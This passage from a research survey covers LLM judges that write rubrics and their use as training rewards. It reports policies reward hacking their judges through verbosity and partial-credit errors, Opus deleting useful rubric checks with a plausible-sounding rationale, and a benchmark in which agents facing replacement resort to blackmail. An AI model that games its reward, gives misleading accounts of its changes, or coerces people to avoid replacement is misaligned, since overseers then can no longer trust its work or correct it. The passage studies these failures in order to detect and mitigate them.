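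Another experiment started from a rubric that Opus had improved after seeing 36 labelled reports. One of its checks was an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted this check in nearly every system, calling it vague in one of its notes. The rubric had initially caught every report with an omission that its writer had not foreseen. After four rounds of revision, it caught 25.0% of them in one run and 8.3% in the other. Across all the revision experiments on this task, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had failed any correct report.

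The same thing happened with human labels. On RAGTruth, a public dataset of answers labelled for faithfulness to their sources, one round of revision lowered the pass rate for faithful answers from 71.4% to 46.4%.

The written explanations for these changes gave little warning. One explanation was that the revision had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit", which sounds like an improvement. The model's own tests did not help either. In one experiment, the judge's verdicts matched those the model intended on 71 or 72 of 72 test reports, but the rubric still failed about 94% of the correct reports.

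Allowing the model only to delete or merge checks avoided the collapse on the security task. A stricter safeguard froze the checks that came from people or labelled examples, and used the Shapley shares to block harmful changes. It kept nine of ten revision sequences within five points of their starting quality. Claude models did all the judging and revising, so other models might drift in different directions. The samples were small, but the largest drops are too big to be due to chance.

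### The transparency of RM-R1 and EvalPlanner

RM-R1's format makes a judgment easier to audit by separating the rubric from the evaluation and asking the judge to justify the weights and to quote or summarise the answers. A reader can search an answer for a quotation, though a summary is harder to check. These features support Chen and colleagues' claim that the judgments are readable, but their main results measure accuracy, which does not show that the rubrics determine the verdicts.

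RM-R1's training gives some reason to doubt that its stated reasons cause its verdicts. The reward depends only on the verdict, and some of the judgments RM-R1 learned to imitate were written by o3 after o3 had been told which answer should win. RM-R1 therefore had some practice in writing plausible arguments for a verdict that was already fixed. Lai and colleagues found that about a third of RM-R1's correct verdicts came with the wrong reasons, which fits this concern, although their test measured the quality of the reasons and not whether they caused the verdict.

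EvalPlanner's plans can be easier to check when they contain something concrete, such as a worked solution that a reader can verify or unit tests that a reader can run but the judge could not. But EvalPlanner's verdict is holistic, with no formula linking it to the checks, and its DPO stage compares judgments that share a plan. Deleting or reversing part of a plan and judging again would show how much the verdict depends on that part.

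No published user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether people find more of a judge's errors when they can read its generated rubric. The nearest evidence is the human test in RubricBench, where people using rubrics written by Gemini chose the right answer 61% of the time. However, they were judging the answers themselves rather than looking for mistakes in a model's judgment.

To test whether written criteria make verdicts easier to audit, a study could show reviewers the same mix of right and wrong verdicts, some alone, some with an ordinary explanation, and some with the criteria and the judge's application of them. It would count both the wrong verdicts reviewers caught and the right ones they rejected, because a persuasive rubric could make people more trusting without making them more accurate. The order of reading may also matter. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier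 study of a tool called EvalGen, in which people's criteria changed as they graded, so a reviewer who approves a rubric before reading the answers might reject it afterwards.

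## Using these judges as the reward when training other models

When a judge supplies the reward in training, its mistakes change the model instead of only distorting a score, as they do when it compares finished chatbots. The model being trained, called the policy, can learn to satisfy the judge's criteria without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking. There are also too many verdicts for people to check one by one. In the medical experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the policy generated 16 answers to each of 12,519 prompts on each of five passes, which required about a million judgments.

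### The cost of a batch

Each training step takes a batch of $B$ prompts and samples $G$ answers to each, so a pointwise judge must score $BG$ answers. Suppose the judge writes $c$ tokens of criteria, then $e$ tokens to apply them and give a score.

| Criteria | Sets of criteria | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Written afresh for every answer | $BG$ | $BG(c+e)$ |
| Written once per prompt and stored | $B$ | $Bc + BGe$ |

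*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used 64 prompts with 32 answers each, or 2,048 answers per step. If a judge writes 300 tokens of criteria and 500 to apply them to an answer, it writes about 1.64 million tokens per step with new criteria for every answer, and 1.04 million with one stored set per prompt. Storing reduces the sets of criteria from 2,048 to 64 but saves only 36% of the tokens, because the judge still has to assess every answer. If each assessment takes only 20 tokens, storing saves more than 90%. The judge must also read the stored criteria each time, though reading takes fewer resources than writing.

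Storing the criteria also makes it affordable to have a stronger model write them. If that model costs ten times as much per token as the judge, writing 64 sets of criteria adds about a fifth to the cost of the 500-token executions. Writing 2,048 sets would cost six times as much as the executions.

Pairwise judges are harder to use as a reward because comparing every pair among 32 answers takes 496 judgments per prompt, or 31,744 for a batch of 64 prompts. Voting over several sampled judgments multiplies any of these counts by the number of samples.

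### What stored criteria give up

The SPCT paper suggests writing and storing principles in advance, then generating the critiques later. This saves computation and lets the judge apply the same standard to every answer to a question. GRPO compares rewards within a group of answers, so if the judge applied a strict rubric to one answer and a lenient rubric to another, GRPO would treat the resulting difference in reward as a difference in quality.

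But criteria written before training can't be based on the answers the policy produces during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier project in which models learned to add long self-evaluations that fooled the judge. A rubric written before the models learned this would probably have no check against it. A judge that writes criteria after reading the answers could add a check, but the answers could also influence the criteria. Rosset and colleagues' early verifier wrote lenient criteria when its prompt included the agent's work, and a policy could learn to write answers that make the judge lenient in this way.

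A compromise is to write one set of criteria for each group of answers after sampling it. SPCT's judge can do this because it reads several answers together. The $G$ answers then share criteria that fit them. The judge writes $B$ sets per step, but must write new ones whenever a prompt comes up again. Another option is to update the rubric writer as well as the policy. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes EvoRubrics, which trains the two together so that the criteria stay useful as the policy improves.

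### Training against a larger model's stored rubrics

Bhattarai and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. GPT-OSS-20B judged the answers, with the rubric and the source passage in its prompt. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question.

A rubric gives partial credit, so GRPO can learn from a group in which every answer is flawed but some are less flawed than others. It also averages out some of the judge's random errors. If the errors on separate criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the reward is that of a single criterion divided by

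$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. With two criteria at weight 3 and four at weight 1, this is 100/22, or about 4.5. A policy can still learn to exploit the judge's consistent errors.

After training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available points on held-out questions, compared with 26.1% before training and 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on question–answer pairs. The same judge scored training and test answers, so the policy may partly have learned that judge's preferences, as the researchers acknowledge. Tests with fixed correct answers are better evidence:

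| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (its hardest part) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

GPQA questions have four choices, so the starting model scored about as well as random guessing. These results come from one training run, and the study does not compare the rubrics with a single overall score from the same judge. It therefore shows that training with stored rubrics can work, but not how much the rubrics contributed.

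### C2's rubrics in training

C2 writes a new rubric for each pair of answers. To test it as a source of rewards, Kawabata and Sugawara took 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts not used to train the judges. They had the base model write eight answers to each prompt, used a tournament of comparisons to produce one preference pair per prompt, and trained the base model on those pairs with DPO. They did this once with C2 as the judge and once with the reasoning judge that uses no rubrics.

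The table shows win rates in percent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o compares the model's answers with a reference model's, and the length-controlled rate corrects for GPT-4o's bias toward long answers. On Arena-Hard, the judge is GPT-4.1.

| Policy | Judge used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | None | 7.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
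| Tulu3-8B-SFT | Reasoning judge | 13.1 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | C2 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 39.2 | 37.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning judge | 41.2 | 38.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | C2 | 44.0 | 40.9 | 74.6 |

C2's length-controlled lead over the reasoning judge was 6.0 points for Tulu3 and 2.7 for Qwen3. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute the smaller lead to Qwen3's less varied answers, which give a better judge fewer differences to pick up on.

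Language models also judged these tests, so C2 might have selected answers that match those models' biases. A further experiment, on questions with fixed correct answers, makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B wrote 16 answers to each question, and each judge picked one. C2's choice was correct on 47.5% of GPQA Diamond questions and 92.6% of MATH500 questions, compared with 44.4% and 90.2% for the reasoning judge. However, C2 used more than twice as much computation per judgment, and these comparisons don't give the reasoning judge extra votes to compensate.

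The DPO test also provides little evidence about reward hacking. The policy wrote all its answers before training, so it could not find a weakness in C2 during training and be rewarded for exploiting it.

### SIGMA: one model as rubric writer, judge and policy

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a safety training method from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, relies even more on self-written rubrics. It uses a single model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to write the training tasks and their rubrics, judge the answers and learn from the verdicts. The underlying values, however, came from a written specification of how the model should behave, which the researchers adapted mainly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

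The model writes and stores the rubrics before it trains on them. It creates tasks in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether an agent has permission to act, and writes a rubric and sample answers for each. It then makes three checks:

1. The good sample answer must pass every item, and the bad ones must fail the items they were written to fail.
2. The rubric and the good answer must agree with the specification.
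3. When the model attempts the two tasks, at least one attempt must fail an item, which removes pairs that are too easy.

If a check fails, the model revises the tasks. This produced 14,274 prompts.

During reinforcement learning, the reward is the share of rubric items that an answer meets multiplied by the share of the specification's eight sections that it respects. An answer that meets four of five items and respects six of the eight sections earns 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model wrote 16 answers with the specification in its prompt, and from those that respected all eight sections, the researchers chose the one with the best rubric score.

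| Test | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions (%) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| InstrumentalEval, power-seeking responses (%) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |

Lower is better in every row. Agentic Misalignment tests whether an email agent that is about to be replaced resorts to blackmail or other unethical acts. Although the training used only single-turn questions, the improvement carried over to quite different situations. SFT did as well as reinforcement learning or better, but it reduced accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 85.2% to 82.0%.

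Rewarding only the specification raised the AgentHarm score to 26.7, worse than before training. Rewarding only the rubrics lowered it to 16.1 but had little effect on Agentic Misalignment. The rubrics and the general specification therefore each added something the other did not. SIGMA also beat earlier methods that use a specification, but those runs lacked rubrics and also used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rubrics' effect.

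### Changing the judge and keeping the rubrics

The choice of judge affects the trained model's scores even when the rubrics stay the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with stored rubrics from an earlier project, Rubrics as Rewards, and changed only the judge. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257, and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 depending on which of five judges supplied the reward. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

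Several judges also encouraged long answers. Before training, 4.2% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, 16.3% did with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 76.4% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score on a sample of HealthBench rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

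Averaging two judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not help. Their combined score was 0.307, between their separate scores of 0.296 and 0.338. The proposed method, RaRE, gives less weight to less certain judges when it combines their ratings. It takes the probability that each judge assigns to every rating from 1 to 5, computes the expected rating $E$ and its variance $V$, and weights the judge by $1/(1+V)$. If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 1 and 5, their expected ratings are 4 and 3 and their weights are 1 and 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, whereas a plain average would be 3.5.

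When the judges' ratings are too far apart, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the group average. This gives the answer an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. Dropping about 5% of answers this way raised the Gemini and DeepSeek result from 0.307 to 0.347. Confidence weighting without dropping reached only 0.330 with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. The best version of RaRE scored 0.364 on HealthBench, clearly better than the best single judge. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 41.2%, about the same as the best judge's 40.6%.

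### How a policy exploits the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured reward hacking directly. Their rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that models generated from reference answers, so the results concern stored rubrics and not criteria that the judge wrote itself. Of the training experiments in this section, only C2 and SIGMA use self-written criteria:

| Study | Who wrote the criteria | When |
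|---|---|---|
| C2 | A generator trained from the judge's base model | For each pair of answers |
| SIGMA | The policy, which is also the judge | Before training |
| Rubric-Grounded RL | A larger model than the judge | Before training |
| RaRE | An earlier project | Before training |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | The makers of RubricHub, using models | Before training |

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubrics. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three reject:

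$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three stronger models reject it. The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt.

With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science, so by the end most of what the policy appeared to have learned was false credit. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science. The HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 with GPT-4o-mini, but kept rising to about 0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini at a similarly increasing rate.

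The judges made three kinds of errors, each about a third of the total. They accepted answers that met only part of a compound requirement, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

GPT-4o-mini's scores, which served as the reward, kept rising after quality had peaked, so they couldn't be used to detect the problem. The researchers instead put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to produce those answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as the policy learned and stopped shrinking when the stronger judges' scores levelled off, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

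### How a policy exploits an incomplete rubric

A more accurate judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

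The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including certain content. Items of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while items about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6%. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the inclusion items, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the items about correctness or things to avoid. It also wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and they did not retrain with a more balanced rubric.

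The size of the reversal also depends on the prompt for judging without a rubric. It instructed the models to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable, but it penalizes the habit that the rubrics encouraged. A comparison by medical experts would better measure how much worse the answers had become.

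*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a policy can also exploit a weighted sum, making up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, as the summary with the wrong dose did in the medicine leaflet example. One remedy is to group criteria and award the group's points only if all of them are met. If the length limit and the dose formed one group worth 6 points, that summary would get 4 points instead of 7 and lose.

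Other remedies change the rubric before or during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes such remedies easier to test by planting known biases in a judge, so that researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit them.
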